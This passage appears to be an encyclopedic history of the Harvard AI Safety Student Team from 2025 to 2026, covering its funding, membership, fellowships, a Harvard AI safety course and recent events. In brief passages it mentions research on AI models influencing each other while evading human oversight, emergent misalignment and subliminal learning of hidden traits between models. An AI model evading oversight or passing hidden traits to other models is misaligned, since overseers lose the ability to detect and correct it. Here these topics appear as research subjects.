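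Sister groups would be poorly placed to help AISST in a funding crisis. *Are we cooked?* (edwardf8, 2026), an account by a student who attended a workshop run by MAIA and AISST, says that college AI safety groups get most of their funding from effective altruist organizations such as Open Philanthropy. A change in Open Philanthropy's priorities could therefore hit many groups at once, including MAIA, which was on the same grant as AISST.

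A single funder can also shape a group without giving it instructions. Open Philanthropy described most of these grants as a way to increase the number of people working on global catastrophic risks, so leaders who wanted a renewal had good reason to show that their members were entering such careers. The 2024 research list would have helped them do so, whether or not it was written for that purpose. There is no evidence that the funder chose AISST's readings or speakers, and the students had held these views before the first grant arrived. The two organizations shared people. Nadeau was on Open Philanthropy's staff by the time of the largest grant, but that grant came from a different program from his, and there is no evidence that he had a part in it.

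## The group from summer 2025 to the end of 2026

AISST carried on after its second set of leaders graduated in 2025. It offered introductory courses that summer and again in spring 2026, and co-sponsored talks that April. Less is public about these years than about earlier ones. AISST does not seem to have publicly named a director for 2025–26 or 2026–27, and its latest membership figure, about 95, probably dates from spring 2025. Harvard began teaching a course on AI safety in autumn 2025, so students no longer had to rely on the group to study the subject.

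### Organizers and members

Jay Chooi is the only organizer from 2025–26 known by name. In September 2025 Chooi, then a senior studying computer science and mathematics, wrote "I help run the AI Safety Student Team at Harvard" in a post by Chooi, Siwek and Wang about a class the three were taking. This could mean that Chooi was the director or one of several organizers. Rhodes House's *Jay Chooi* gives May 2026 as Chooi's graduation date, so the group probably had new leaders again by that autumn, but their names are not public.

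Chooi won a Rhodes Scholarship and became a research fellow at MATS, which pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors, to study how AI models can influence each other while evading human oversight. Davies, Nadeau, Wu and Jurkovic had also stayed in the field. People willing to run a safety club were probably already heading into AI safety, so these careers are weak evidence of the group's effect on ordinary members. AISST displays the logos of organizations that have hired its members, but doesn't name the members or give numbers.

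The figure of 95 members comes from an undated page inviting AISST's introductory fellows to apply for membership by 27 April. The page is most likely from spring 2025. Harvard Magazine counted about 60 members in March 2024, so a rise to 95 by that April would have been very sudden, and the page mentions the US AI Safety Institute, a name the government dropped in June 2025. However, AISST may have reused an old page and changed only the deadline, in which case both the member count and the institute's name could have been out of date.

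If so, membership grew by more than half in about a year. The members came from Harvard College and the university's schools of engineering, arts and sciences, government, law and business. The early membership had included MIT students, so the number from Harvard had grown even faster than total membership. It is not known how many of the 95 were active.

Joining had also become more formal. Davies had looked for people who were considering a career in alignment, whereas AISST now generally expected applicants to have finished one of its introductory fellowships. Members could use the office at any hour, and they had weekly meetings, talks by researchers and a weekend workshop each semester.

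The founders of AISST were mostly worried about AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. By September 2025 the group's mission statement also covered people using AI to design chemical or biological weapons, and automation that leaves humanity unable to steer its own future. The Berkman Klein Center's *Get Involved @ BKC* (2025), a handout for students from that month, calls AISST "a community of technical, law, and policy students". It mostly emphasizes the reading groups, while the group's home page leads with research. The handout was probably the better guide for newcomers, since most students would encounter the reading groups first.

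### The courses in 2025 and 2026

On 29 May 2025 AISST invited applications for two summer fellowships, an eight-week technical one and a seven-week policy one. Both had groups in Cambridge and online. The Cambridge groups were open to students and recent graduates of any Boston-area university, incoming students, and professionals spending the summer in the city.

The Cambridge groups kept the usual two-hour meetings, with time to read during the meeting. The online groups, which let people outside Boston take part, met for one hour, and AISST expected fellows to read for about an hour beforehand. In 2022 Davies and Marks had found reading at home less effective, but few online fellows would have wanted to read in silence on a video call.

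Both fellowships lasted eight weeks in spring 2026, with applications due on 4 February, and students could take both. The technical course began much as the 2022 one did, with the reasons for expecting powerful AI and the ways that training can go wrong. It also covered current plans for making human-level and more capable AI safe, and how well those plans work on existing systems. The 2022 organizers had wanted to teach the inner workings of neural networks earlier, but the spring 2026 description still lists them fourth of five topics. The list may not follow the order of the classes.

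The policy course had changed more. In spring 2025 AISST was still asking about audits and hardware controls. A year later, the questions AISST listed were more about strategy:

- **Export controls.** Training advanced AI takes large numbers of specialized chips, so a government can try to slow a rival by restricting their sale. Fellows considered how well the American controls had worked.
- **Competition with China.** They discussed whether the United States should put winning first or work more closely with China on safety.
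- **Liability.** If developers have to pay for the harm their systems cause, they have a financial reason to be careful even where no regulator has written detailed rules. The course treated this alongside private forms of governance.
- **The overall goal.** Fellows compared a pause in AI development, American dominance and international cooperation.

These questions leave more room for disagreement than the earlier ones. Someone who wants a pause and someone who wants the United States to win can both support audits, but they will want different things from export controls. The new list also requires some knowledge of American politics, so a group with members from the law and government schools was better placed to teach it than the mostly technical club of 2022.

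Parts of the group's website are out of date, and its admissions figures may be too. The AI Safety Student Team advertised its spring 2026 technical course on a page that lists only four past rounds, the last in autumn 2023. The group still reports more than a hundred applicants and an acceptance rate of about half for both its technical and policy courses, but the policy page had the same sentence a year earlier. The figures are best read as a rough average over several years.

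### The conference on artificial general intelligence

In May 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended a $140,000 grant for a three-day conference that AISST planned to hold with the Berkman Klein Center. According to Good Ventures, the conference would bring together researchers, public intellectuals and policymakers to discuss "how to navigate a world transformed by artificial general intelligence". The grant was nearly as large as the November 2023 grant for the group's office lease.

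It is unclear whether the conference took place. No date, program, list of speakers, recording or account of its results seems to be public. The organizers may have held it privately, as people often do when they want policymakers to speak freely, or they may have postponed or canceled it. The Berkman Klein Center helped host a two-day retreat with an association of privacy professionals in June 2025, but that was a different event, on digital policy in general.

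### Harvard's own course

In September 2025, Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who had been a guest speaker at AISST, began teaching CS 2881R, a graduate-level course on AI safety. The course partly filled the gap Wu had seen in Harvard's classes.

Barak's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) says the course would focus on measurement and scale. Developers can usually improve whatever they can measure, but safety failures such as cheating are hard to define and may appear only in the worst cases. Scale matters because AI systems keep growing, and a safety method that works now may work better or worse on a larger system.

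The course's interest form received 274 responses. Barak limited the number of places and asked applicants to complete a "homework zero", in which they reproduced a version of an experiment on emergent misalignment. In that experiment, researchers train a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior and find that it also behaves badly in unrelated situations. The course had 65 students, according to its official evaluation (Harvard, 2025). Of the 35 who gave an overall rating, two thirds called the course excellent. The average rating was 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department.

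Students attended 13 long seminars, many with guests from AI companies and research groups, and completed a final project. Chooi took the course, and Harvard's *Student Final Projects* (2025) lists Chooi's work with three other students on subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a hidden trait from another through seemingly unrelated data. For example, a model can acquire a preference for owls from lists of numbers. The course ran again in autumn 2026. Barak (2026) posted notes on October lectures by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones and the AI researcher John Schulman.

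The course does some of AISST's old work better than a club can. Students get academic credit, feedback from teaching staff and money for computing. Attendance is mandatory, whereas many of the 2022 fellows dropped out. AISST's access to well-known researchers is also less of an advantage than it was, because some of them, such as Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, have spoken to both the group and the course.

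AISST is still much easier to get into than the class, which had room for fewer than a quarter of the people who filled in the form, though some of them may never have applied. Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) also requires students to be comfortable with proofs and probability and able to train a basic neural network. AISST asks its technical fellows only to know the basic concepts of machine learning, and its policy fellows need no experience in the field. Undergraduates who are curious about AI safety but unprepared for a graduate seminar still have good reason to start with AISST.

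The group can also spend longer on policy than Barak's class can, and gives it eight weeks. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, Barak calls the class a "tasting menu" and says that many of its topics deserve courses of their own. Harvard Law School has also begun to offer such courses. One covers the law's role in regulating AI and is described in Harvard Law Bulletin's *‘We don’t know what the risks are’* (2026). Another covers the values and anxieties behind the technology and is described in Harvard Law Today's *Are you an AI idealist, alarmist, or skeptic?* (2026).

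AISST's ties to AI companies weaken independence from them as an argument for the group. Barak works part-time on alignment at OpenAI. He told students this was a potential conflict of interest and invited them to raise any concerns. As a student club, AISST has no such employer, but it advertises its connections to OpenAI and Anthropic as a benefit of membership, and members who hope to work at those companies may also be reluctant to criticize them.

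A course cannot easily replace the community, because a class ends in December, while AISST members keep an office, a circle of colleagues and contact with older students who have found jobs in the field. The community is also the expensive part of what AISST offers. There is no known grant for the group's running costs after October 2024, and its donation page, *AISST*, names only two donors. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving has offered to help other universities with the administrative costs of courses like Barak's. If such courses reach the same students for less money, AISST may find its office harder to justify, though there is no sign that the funder has drawn that conclusion.

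### Recognition and the latest evidence

The DSO began approving new clubs again in early 2025, but it is not publicly known whether the office has recognized AISST since then. The last clear statement is from March 2024, when Harvard Magazine reported that the group was still unrecognized.

Despite the rule on co-sponsorship, AISST's joint events with parts of Harvard do not show whether the group has been recognized. The Berkman Klein Center lists a series with AISST in autumn 2024 as well as the one in spring 2025. The first came before the DSO had resumed approvals, so the center probably worked with AISST while it was still unrecognized.

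The growth in membership may have made the university-wide route to recognition more practical. With 95 members in six schools, AISST would easily have been large and varied enough, and the Berkman Klein Center might have agreed to be its administrative home. Chooi still could not have been president, because the rules barred College students from that role. There is no evidence that the group applied.

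The latest AISST event with a firm date was a lunchtime talk on 10 April 2026, part of an AI governance series that the group co-sponsored with the Harvard Law Artificial Intelligence Association, a student organization. Harvard Law School's *AI Policy at the Frontier* (2026) lists two speakers. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, had been central to SB 53, California's transparency law for advanced AI, and was due to discuss state legislation and efforts in Washington to override it. Fin Moorhouse, of the research organization Forethought, was to speak about how far and how fast AI might advance.

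No dated AISST activity from autumn 2026 is public. The best evidence that the group still existed is *Getting into AI law and policy*, a page by the Harvard Law Artificial Intelligence Association that was online that November and recommended AISST's introductory fellowships as one of three places to start. The page is undated, and the association may not have checked whether a course was running. But the association had organized talks with AISST that spring and would probably have heard if the group had closed.
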